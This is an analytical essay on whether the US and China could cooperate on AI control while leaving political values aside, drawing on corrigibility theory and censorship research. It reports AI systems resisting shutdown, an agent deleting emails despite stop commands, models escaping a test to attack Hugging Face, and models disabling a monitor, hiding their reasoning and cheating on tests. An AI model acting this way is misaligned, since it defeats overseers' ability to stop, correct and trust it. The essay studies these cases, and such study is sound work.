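# Separating AI control from AI values as a basis for US–China cooperation

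## Two meanings of alignment and the case for separating them

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want them to. This definition doesn't specify which people or what they want, and researchers, companies and governments have come to use the term in two ways. Some call a system aligned if it stays under human control, others if its answers fit a chosen set of moral or political values. The United States and China, home to the companies that build the most capable models, both have good reason to care about control but are unlikely to agree on values. The proposal is therefore that they work together on control and leave values to each government.

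The two meanings can lead to opposite judgments of the same behavior. A Chinese chatbot will typically decline to discuss the Chinese army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, makes companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba submit their models for testing, and many of the test questions touch on politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. The regulator sees the refusal as successful alignment, while an American critic would call it a failure because the system withholds the truth from the user.

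The other case involves Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta. In February 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw, which had access to Yue's inbox, began deleting emails and continued despite repeated commands to stop. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that Yue had to step in physically. By Yue's account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent had lost an instruction to ask for approval during "context compaction", the step in which such software condenses a long conversation so that the model can go on processing it. Almost anyone would call this a failure, whatever their politics. Who gives the commands still matters a little, though, because if a thief had taken over the account and typed them, Yue would have wanted the agent to ignore them.

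### Control, content and whose instructions count

*Control alignment* means making an AI system stay correctable, stoppable and honest with its overseers, so that it does not cause a catastrophe on its own. The nearest technical notion is corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues defined in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out their definition as four conditions. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes over time.

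Later writers have narrowed this. The philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem difficult, since a system that does nothing is easy to stop. Thorstad narrows the problem further, to cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The narrow version is attractive for two governments that distrust each other because it gives them less to disagree about.

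*Content alignment* means making a system's outputs conform to a chosen set of moral, cultural or political values. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold the *core socialist values*, a set of twelve that includes harmony, patriotism and the rule of law, and that the Communist Party made official in 2012 (The Diplomat, 2025). American companies also do content alignment when they train a model to avoid slurs or to treat both political parties alike, but they mostly choose the values themselves.

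A system's *principal* is the person or body whose instructions it should follow. Calling a system "misaligned" is meaningless without specifying with whom. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". The report surveys the evidence and has an advisory panel drawn from more than thirty countries and international organisations, including China. Under its definition, the silent chatbot is aligned with its developer but misaligned with its user, whereas OpenClaw acted against the intentions of its only principal.

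*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. They consider only active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, and leave aside the slower kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they are no longer in charge. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more loosely, as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

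The gap between these definitions began to matter in practice in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of loss of control. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), disagreed, saying that the agent did what its testers asked and cheated to do it. Both descriptions can be true. The European definition comes close to fitting, since OpenAI plainly did not direct the attack, but the stricter one does not obviously fit, because the immediate consequences were limited (Booth, 2026).

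Chinese usually has a single term for both meanings, 价值对齐 (*jiàzhí duìqí*), literally "value alignment". *AI for China's Courts* (2026) quotes marketing material for Faxin, a language model for China's courts, that promises "a correct political orientation, public opinion guidance, and value alignment", where the term can only refer to content. Chinese legal scholarship also uses it for preventing self-replication and shutdown avoidance, which are matters of control. One Chinese critic of the term, Wang, a senior researcher at the technology company Tencent's research institute, discusses fears of a runaway superintelligence together with the lists of principles that American companies write for their chatbots. Wang's essay, *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept*, rejects both on the grounds that nobody can define the values and nobody has the authority to speak for humanity. This is a serious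 objection to content alignment, but it has much less force against an off switch, which people can use without first agreeing on what justice is. The essay does not address that difference. English speakers who say "value alignment" are often no clearer. If a Chinese official offers to cooperate on 价值对齐, an American listener cannot tell from the term alone whether the official means runaway systems, acceptable speech or both.

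### The separation claim

The *separation claim* is that rivals can work together on control alignment while leaving content alignment to each state. Its strongest form rests on three premises: both countries lose if anyone's AI escapes control, neither has to share the other's values to prevent that, and rivals have cooperated on such dangers before.

When the US and China compete, one side's setback is usually the other's gain. An escaped AI system would be different, because it could do damage through networks that cross every border, and the country that built it would have no special protection. The July incident was a small example, since the victim was a company with no part in the test. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warn that the race between the two countries risks driving all of humanity "off a cliff".

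Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In the same report, from February 2026, they judged that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require. They also judged that the worrying behaviour seen until then had appeared in laboratories, but five months later OpenAI's models were inside another company's systems.

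Laboratory evidence that models resist shutdown needs careful reading. Thorstad examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen leading models solve maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, the models learned that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to accept shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how or why to comply.

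Thorstad concludes that this experiment only weakly supports fears of catastrophe, because it used one task, nothing harmful was at stake, and the trouble persisted mainly in one model. That seems right. The experiment is better evidence that models continue past a stop signal when their instructions are unclear than that they try to preserve themselves. The incident with Yue's inbox suggests the same. Still, the separation claim requires only that a disaster would hurt both sides, not that it is likely. But a government that thinks the danger is remote will not give up much time or secrecy to reduce it.

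The second premise, that neither side needs the other's values, is appealing because the four conditions of corrigibility concern the relation between a system and the people in charge of it. They contain nothing about free speech, religion or the leading role of a party. A method that makes a model halt on command would work in both Beijing and San Francisco, though a different principal would give the command in each. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of a technique that reliably lowers the risk of a system copying or improving itself without human approval. A state could share it if sharing reduced the danger for everyone and gave away no sensitive commercial or military information. In January 2026, a law professor made a similar argument in China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, proposing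 to ask which aspects of AI need shared rules to prevent collective harm. The professor wrote that this approach leaves room for "plurality in values and systems".

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification while each aimed missiles at the other. Bucknall and colleagues attribute such cooperation to interests. Rivals cooperate when neither can manage a risk alone, as when Washington and Beijing agreed to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency. The leader in a technology may give something away because it is safer if the other side has it too. Rivals also cooperate to make each other's conduct more predictable, or to share expenses that neither wants to bear alone. None of these motives depends on shared values, but each side must believe that it will gain at least as much as it loses, which is harder to judge with AI than it was with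 missiles.

### What working together means

The claim covers both joint research and agreements, which are not equally demanding. Bucknall and colleagues divide *cooperation* into *coordination*, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue a common goal independently and in parallel, and *collaboration*, in which they do the work jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, but each government could choose whether to act on it. Their example of collaboration is the joint testing exercise of the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models.

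Parties to a joint statement can each interpret "good" in their own way, but two teams testing a model together have to agree on what counts as a bad result before they can score it. Disagreements about values that a statement would hide therefore emerge early in joint testing.

Much of the discussion concerns *red lines*, which are behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have, such as replicating itself without approval. Scientists from both countries have signed joint statements on them. A red line is more useful if each side can check that the other observes it. *Verification* means the technical methods for checking another party's claims about its AI systems or computing.

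Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. *Track I* talks are between governments. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026, when President Trump hosted Xi in Washington. *Track II* talks are between unofficial experts, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which scientists draw up consensus statements. *Track 1.5* talks mix officials and outsiders. Experts in Track II talks can speak freely because they bind nobody, but this also limits the value of any agreement they reach.

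### Four questions

The separation claim could fail in several ways, and evidence about one may not bear on another, so it is best treated as four questions.

1. *Can anyone define control without choosing values?* The conditions of corrigibility look neutral, but somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and whose command to stop the system must obey. A ruling party might well put its own fall on the list of catastrophes.

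2. *Do the technical methods come apart?* Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. The raters can reward deference to a stop command or silence about Tiananmen, and the procedure is the same. If the methods are shared, a country that helps its rival with control may be helping with censorship as well. It may also be helping the rival build better AI. Bucknall and colleagues cite this very method as a case of a *capability externality*, a gain in what a system can do that comes as a side effect of research meant to make it safer.

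3. *Do the two states' rules keep them apart?* A Chinese safety standard lists 31 risks and puts violations of core socialist values at the top, according to the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Engineers may see two separate problems where the law gives their employer a single checklist.

4. *Does diplomacy succeed when it leaves values out?* Silence about values might mean that the two sides have found common ground, or only that neither has asked what the other meant. The September agreement shows how hard it can be to tell. In the texts that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue". Both promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.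 Neither passage mentions values, and neither explains what an incident is.

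## Whether control can be defined without choosing values

The separation claim assumes that people can define control of an AI system without first deciding what the system ought to value. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this for years, usually with a single developer in mind rather than two rival states. Their work can establish whether a neutral definition is coherent and what it leaves undecided, but not whether either government would accept it.

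### The simple thesis

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides alignment into a technical problem, how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative problem, which values or principles to encode. Gabriel then asks whether the two are independent. On what Gabriel calls the "simple thesis", engineers can solve the technical problem first and then encode whatever values people like. If that were true, the United States and China could develop the encoding method together and each use it with its own values.

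Gabriel doubts that control can be defined without choosing values, because a way of building a system may suit some values better than others. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that one should always choose the act that produces the most happiness, since both choose whatever makes a total largest. Rights forbid certain treatment of a person however much others would gain, and Gabriel expects it to be hard to guarantee that a maximising system will respect them. Having the system learn from human examples still involves choosing values, because someone has to decide whose example it follows.

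Gabriel concludes only that it "seems possible" that the methods influence which values people can encode. Part of the argument is also dated, because it relied on agents in 2020 being unable to handle reasons, and today's language models discuss reasons fluently. But a 2025 review of the field, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, supports the main worry. It describes the split as a convenient way to limit a paper's scope, but one that obscures how the two sides interact.

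The separation claim is much weaker than the simple thesis. It requires a few constraints to hold whatever the system's other values are, but it doesn't require one method to work equally well for every set of values. However, "always stop when told" has the same structure as a right, because it must hold however much reward the system would gain by continuing. Gabriel expects a maximising system to handle this kind of rule badly.

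### Definitions with a blank in them

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Christiano tried to define alignment without choosing values. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this *intent alignment* in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns A's motive rather than its success, so if A buys apples because it believes that H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is mistaken but still aligned.

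The operator, H, can be anyone, which makes the definition neutral but too broad to support the separation claim. If H wants a chatbot that doesn't discuss Tiananmen, an intent-aligned chatbot won't discuss it. Intent alignment therefore includes content alignment whenever the operator cares about content. Two governments that agreed to work on intent alignment without restriction would also be agreeing to help each other with censorship. Christiano also concedes that "what H wants" is unclear, and counts clarifying it as part of the problem.

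*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out requirements for a system that can be shut down, and they don't depend on what goals its programmers give it. The paper considers a system that maximises a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Almost any such formula gives the system a reason to avoid being turned off, since it can usually score higher by continuing to run. The programmers have written a first version of their goals, which may contain mistakes, and want to combine it with a rule that rewards shutting down. The combination should make the system shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Any successor the system builds should also shut down when the button is pressed. If no one presses the button, the system should pursue the programmers' goals.

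Meeting the requirements proved difficult. If shutting down scores too low, the system gains by preventing people from pressing the button, and if it scores too high, the system gains by provoking them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the shutdown score so that the system's expected score is the same whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues showed that their version of this remedy fails, because the system would not give up even a little of its score to make sure that machines it builds also obey the button.

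It would also have an odd incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The adjustment makes the system value each action as if nobody will press the button. If the system builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The system therefore values building the arm at 10, and builds it. These failures come from the structure of the formula and would trouble a Chinese laboratory as much as an American one, so they are plausible subjects for shared research.

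### A formal sketch

Let U stand for the principal's goal and let a *policy* be the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Control alignment then looks roughly like this. Among all possible policies, choose the one with the highest expected U, provided that:

- P(the system stops, given that the principal orders it to stop) ≥ 1 − ε
- P(the system deceives its overseer) ≤ δ
- P(the system causes a catastrophe) ≤ κ

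P means probability, and ε, δ and κ are small numbers. If ε is 0.001, the system may ignore one stop command in a thousand. The three conditions define a set of permitted policies without referring to U. Beijing could use a U that rewards upholding core socialist values, and Washington could use one that rewards frank answers, but both would choose a policy from the same set.

A system could satisfy the stop condition by making sure that nobody ever gives the order to stop. It might hide its mistakes or disable the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues therefore also require that the system have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.

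Two researchers have since turned such ideas into working constructions. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a system five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the assigned task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can compensate for a safety violation. In the simplest, one-step case, the probability of a violation is at most C × ε, where ε measures errors in the learned scores and in planning, and C shrinks as the designer widens the gaps between the weights. The task score can be any bounded function, so it corresponds to the open U. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, meaning that a system can obey every order and still do harm, or do good while ignoring orders.

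*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts nearly any goal into one that accepts correction. The method first lets the system refuse corrections without penalty, then calculates how well each action would serve the original goal if the system refused. It rewards the system by that amount whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting, so the system no longer gains anything by resisting.

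Hudson tried the idea on two Chinese language models and one American one. The models faced coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. When Hudson gave them the converted version of the goal, they did so 1% of the time, and their attempts to disguise their reasoning from the monitor fell from 17% to almost zero. They still tried to cheat in 92% of cases, about as often as before. These results are what one would expect if control is separable from the rest of a system's goals. However, Hudson changed only the written instructions, so they are weak evidence about what training would achieve.

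U is restricted even here, because Hudson's guarantee excludes goals that assign value to their own survival. A government that wanted a system whose political commitments nobody could ever change, including its own successors in office, would be asking for an excluded goal.

### Where values return

The conditions leave U blank, but they use words that the mathematics takes for granted.

Any definition of control has to specify a principal, the party whose intentions the system should follow. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls a system "developer-aligned" if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend, and notes that such a system may refuse its users' instructions and so leave them with less control. In the AXRP interview, Christiano moves from what "you" want to what "we" want, and then to a system at cross purposes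 with "humanity". The shift is harmless in conversation, but what these three want can conflict. Each government can mostly choose the principals within its own country, but this becomes difficult when a system crosses a border. If an American firm runs a Chinese model on its own servers and the Chinese developer orders it to stop, either company could be the single principal the definition requires. This dispute is more about jurisdiction than morality, and diplomats have some experience with jurisdictional disputes.

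The word "catastrophe" is harder to define without choosing values, because defining it requires a measure of harm and a threshold, and both involve judgments about what matters. Nayebi describes catastrophic states as ones that "humans deem negative", without specifying which humans. The score for avoiding irreversible effects leaves a similar choice to the designer, who must list what the system should leave undisturbed, such as the power supply.

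Even stopping can require a judgment about harm. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that receives a shutdown signal while it is constructing a building. Halting all the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but shutting down safely might require parts of the system to keep running for days. Similarly, Thorstad ties the shutdown requirement to specified circumstances because different circumstances may call for different behaviour.

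The two governments could agree on a very high threshold of harm. Both would count a system that killed millions of people as out of control. At a lower threshold, Beijing might want to include mass unrest and Washington the subversion of an election. But a high threshold would exclude many incidents, probably including the intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face in July 2026. Gabriel finds the same trade-off in human rights. Duties not to harm people have wide support but settle few decisions, while duties to provide for them would settle more but have less support.

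Whether an AI system deceives its overseers depends partly on who they are. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the survey by Bengio and colleagues, calls a system deceptively aligned if its behaviour at first makes its human overseers wrongly think it is well aligned. Those overseers may not include ordinary users. A chatbot that tells the public a falsehood on official orders deceives the public but not the officials, who know what it is doing.

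Nayebi's rule is stricter because it requires every sentence the system produces to follow from the facts and its observations. His model contains only one human, who is both user and overseer. If a joint standard extended the rule to all users, a system could refuse to discuss Tiananmen, since a refusal need not contain a false sentence, but it could not claim that nothing happened there. Beijing would therefore have a reason to prefer a standard that covers only overseers. Negotiators also cannot avoid the issue just by penalising "deception". Soares and colleagues warn that a system with an incentive to mislead would look for ways to influence its programmers' beliefs without meeting the definition of deception.

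"Human control" is ambiguous even when everyone agrees who gives the orders. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. An operator who can halt every machine in a data centre and a state that can give the operator orders both have control, but in different senses. If the state uses those machines to rule people who have no say, most of those people may have lost control of their lives even though no machine has disobeyed anyone. A treaty clause requiring AI to remain "under human control" would be satisfied in all of these cases unless it specified which humans must have control.

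### One agent, two principals

Suppose the same agent, bound by the same three conditions, serves first a principal in Beijing and then one in Washington. Each asks it what happened around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and later, when it is halfway through a long task, orders it to stop. The likely judgments are as follows.

| Principal | Input | What the agent does | Beijing's judgment | Washington's judgment |
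|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Political question | Declines to answer | Success | Failure |
| American | Political question | Describes the killings | Failure | Success |
| Chinese | Stop command | Stops | Success | Success |
| American | Stop command | Stops | Success | Success |

The governments would probably judge both stops alike and disagree about both answers. Their agreement depends on neither asking what the long task was. If the agent had been sending banned photographs from 1989 to a foreign archive when the Chinese principal stopped it, both governments would still accept that it obeyed, but Washington would call the order censorship. They can agree on whether a system obeys without agreeing on which orders people should give it.

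### Whether control favours whoever holds it

The most serious objection to the separation claim is that control, even if defined in neutral terms, could favor autocrats in practice. A perfectly controllable system works as well for a censor or an autocrat as for anyone else, and may be worth more to them because human censors and police officers sometimes hesitate, leak documents or refuse orders. A ruler who could replace them with machines that never do so would be more secure.

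*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities, may seize power from humanity if it is misaligned, and that the people who hold it may use it to seize power themselves if it is aligned. Misuse on that scale requires alignment, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that does not reliably do what they want. The paper mentions corrigibility in particular, since a system that does not resist outside correction also does not resist being repurposed, and it notes that a dictator may control the designers.

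A milder version of the worry applies to existing systems. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that people who set an AI's constraints can coerce its users through it. Whether they do depends on background conditions, presumably including whether users can switch to another system.

The objection is valid, but it applies more to autonomous agents than to chatbots. A censor can use content alignment to make a chatbot avoid a topic, and a reliable stop command adds little. A ruler who wants to hand surveillance or policing to autonomous agents needs assurance that they will remain under control, which control research would help provide.

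Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the conflict is unavoidable. In principle, designers could align a system with everyone who has moral claims, and not only with the group that owns it. But this means choosing values, which the separation claim is meant to avoid. Designers might also aim for partial alignment, enough to prevent a takeover but not enough for the system's owners to use it for an elaborate plan, although such a system might still pose both risks. They put more hope in governance. A race between states encourages recklessness of every kind, so slowing the race should reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse. This argument favours agreements between Washington and Beijing more clearly than it favours joint research.

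Another reply is that a catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who dislike the Chinese government. Suppose shared research lowers the chance of a catastrophe by Δp, a catastrophe would do harm L to the United States, and the firmer control China gains over its own AI systems would do harm M. Sharing is then worthwhile for the United States if Δp × L > M. Since L could be enormous, even a small Δp might be enough, though Δp cannot exceed the chance of a catastrophe without sharing.

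Beijing also has its own reasons to want obedient systems and will work on them with or without American help. The help therefore adds less to both repression and safety, which weakens both the objection and the reply. What matters is the ratio of added repression to added safety, which depends on the kind of control the two countries share. An autocrat gains less from being able to halt a system than from being able to redirect it at will. Hudson recommends deciding carefully who may send a system corrections and which changes they may make, possibly with an oversight body. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires effective controllability, treats control as a last line of defence for when alignment fails, but acknowledges that who may interrupt or override a system is a problem of governance. Joint work restricted to stopping systems and making them report honestly to their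 overseers would therefore be easier to defend than joint work on making them do whatever their owners want. Even then, much of M falls on people living under censorship, whom neither government has to take into account.

The remaining reply is that people with different moral outlooks can agree on minimum principles for a limited subject, each for their own reasons. Gabriel takes this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it an *overlapping consensus*. For example, some people support human rights because they hold life sacred, and others because rights promote welfare. Beijing might similarly want reliable stop commands because a runaway system could threaten the Party, and Washington because such a system could threaten American power grids, so both could accept the same clause. More recently, *Societal and technological progress* (2025) supports this approach. It treats deep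 disagreement as a lasting part of social life and focuses on how people can live together rather than on which single set of values is correct.

Gabriel is more cautious about whether such a consensus exists. Gabriel discusses a study of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but substantial disagreement about how to interpret them, and concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". A real consensus would have to give concrete guidance and keep people's support after they had seen it in practice. A stop command is fairly concrete, because inspectors from both countries could watch whether a machine halts, but "catastrophe" and "human control" are much less so.

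Rawls's idea is also about people, regarded as free and equal, but the parties here would be two governments. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people who did not know their own beliefs or position in society would want opportunities for human control of AI, partly because they value their own autonomy. Someone who did not know whether they would be the censor or the dissident would accept the stop command, but would also want a say in who can issue it.

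## Whether the technical methods and their effects come apart

Even if the two governments agreed on a definition of control, engineers would still have to build it into a model, and their usual methods also work for censorship. That alone does not refute the separation claim, since a laboratory can use one method for two purposes. The harder question is whether the two kinds of training affect each other inside a model. Political refusals and safety behaviour might depend on the same internal mechanisms, so that nobody could change one without changing the other. Even if the mechanisms are separate, training for one behaviour might have side effects on the other. The two might also be independent, in which case a laboratory could remove the censorship from a Chinese model without changing its safety behaviour. Experiments since 2025 offer some support for each possibility, though few measured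 anything close to control.

### How preference training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which leaves it able to write almost anything. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then turns it into an assistant. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to give every answer a score. If two answers score R₁ and R₂, the reward model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first with probability

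1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The first model then answers new prompts, and the developers adjust its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually also penalise it for drifting too far from where it started.

A single score has to reflect both how useful an answer is and how much harm it might do. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so it is unclear which one a labeller should call better. Dai and colleagues therefore had labellers judge helpfulness and harm separately. Labellers first marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked each pair of answers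 once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings produced a reward R. The harmlessness rankings and safety marks produced a separate *cost* C, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

The goal of training is then to make the average reward as high as possible while keeping C at or below zero for every answer. Nobody can guarantee this for every answer a model might give, so Dai and colleagues settled for a limit on the average:

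maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ 0

J_R is the average reward, and J_C is the average cost plus a margin, d, which developers can raise to make the limit stricter. Because the limit applies to an average, harmless answers can offset a harmful one. That may be tolerable for rude jokes, but it is a poor safeguard where a single answer could be catastrophic.

The method solves the problem by penalizing harm. Training pushes the model towards a higher J_R − λJ_C, where the penalty weight λ rises while the average harm score J_C exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small model. Between rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still drew harmful answers from it.

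*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors developed since 2023, including one that requires the limit to hold with high confidence and another that replaces the reinforcement learning with simpler supervised training. Its own method applies the trade-off while the model is answering, without changing the weights. These changes affect how developers enforce the limit, but somebody still has to decide which answers count against it.

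### One equation, two uses

A model asked what happened in Beijing in June 1989 might describe the killings, for a reward of 3, or decline to answer, for a reward of 0.5. If one laboratory's labellers consider both answers harmless, each gets a cost of −1. Training favours the answer with the higher R − λC, where R is the reward, C is the cost and λ is the weight given to the cost. The description scores 3 + λ and the refusal 0.5 + λ, so training favours the description whatever the value of λ.

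A second laboratory tells its labellers to count damage to the nation's image as a harm, which gives the description a harm rating of 2. Its overall score drops to 3 − 2λ, while the refusal still scores 0.5 + λ. The refusal scores higher once λ passes about 0.83, and λ will keep rising until it passes that point, because the description breaks the limit. The two laboratories could run identical code and differ only in their instructions to labellers.

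In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) likewise call alignment methods in general "purpose-agnostic tools". They report that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. If a company trains a model on the whole set at once, the model learns the political refusals together with the others.

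This complicates the earlier formal sketch of control, in which the goal U contained the values and the conditions on stopping, deception and catastrophe stayed fixed. Safe RLHF also attaches a limit to a goal, but here values also enter through the limit. They don't have to. If the cost is 1 when a program keeps running after a stop command and 0 when it halts, an engineer can read it from a log, and engineers in Beijing and San Francisco would get the same number. Values enter preference training through its labels, and a laboratory can choose labels that contain hardly any.

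### How much each method depends on values

Alignment methods differ in how much people must settle about right and wrong before they can use them.

| Method | What people must supply | Value content |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Many judgments about which answer is better | Much |
| Written constitutions | A text of principles for the model to follow | Much |
| Refusal training | Examples of requests to decline | Some |
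| Interpretability | Examples of the behaviour under study | Little |
| Tests for dangerous autonomy | A task and a threshold | Little |
| Verification | A claim and a way to measure it | Little |

In preference training, labellers choose the better of two answers. "Better" covers everything from grammar to politics, and labellers cannot rank two answers about Taiwan without some view of Taiwan. A written constitution replaces many of those judgments with a document. In Anthropic's version, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a set of principles, and developers then train it on the resulting preferences. If a company publishes the document, outsiders can at least see which values it chose. But Ball and Hackemann observe that rewriting guidelines takes less work than collecting new preferences, which makes the values easier to swap. They mention a chatbot that the Chinese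 regulator announced in May 2024, whose guidelines draw on Xi Jinping's 14-point political philosophy.

Refusal training requires less, only a line between requests to answer and requests to decline. Much of that line is uncontroversial, since no government wants a chatbot to help terrorists build bombs, but the rest is open. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) presents a training method that lets whoever deploys a model decide which political prompts count as harmful. In its main example, the model declines requests for propaganda or targeted persuasion and answers other political questions. The researchers also take care to check that the model does not start refusing innocent questions, but a censor could draw the line elsewhere and benefit from the same checks.

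Filters, like refusal training, require a description of unwanted material. Developers apply some filters to training data and others to finished answers. Ball and Hackemann recount that Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations. To learn how a model represents deception, they need examples of deception but no theory of when lying is wrong. Similarly, the US and Chinese governments can interpret the results of a test of whether a model can copy itself to another machine in the same way, although someone has to choose how much success counts as dangerous. Verification involves the fewest value judgements. For example, checking whether a data centre contains the number of chips its owner declared only requires counting them.

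A method that depends on few values can still be used to promote any values. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) used measurements of an Alibaba model's internal activity to change how often it refused. They could make it refuse political questions less often, or raise its refusal rate on world politics from 25% to 72% with only a modest effect on other subjects. So two partners can use the ranking to judge how much they must agree on before they start, but not whether sharing the results would be wise.

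### What Chinese models refuse

Researchers have to measure censorship before they can find out whether it interacts with anything else in a model. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) cites a study in which Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions and found refusal rates from 10% to 60%, with stronger censorship in Chinese.

Some censorship happens outside the model. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked DeepSeek's online service to comment on 646 sensitive topics. It sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which probably came from a separate filter. Such a filter can hardly affect how the model itself behaves. But *R1dacted* (2025) also found censorship in the weights of DeepSeek's R1, where it could interact with other training.

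A model's country of origin is an imperfect guide to which political content it will refuse. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 censorship prompts in *R1dacted*, and those 13 were mostly about Tiananmen. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refuse political content that has negligible malicious intent. But in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others.

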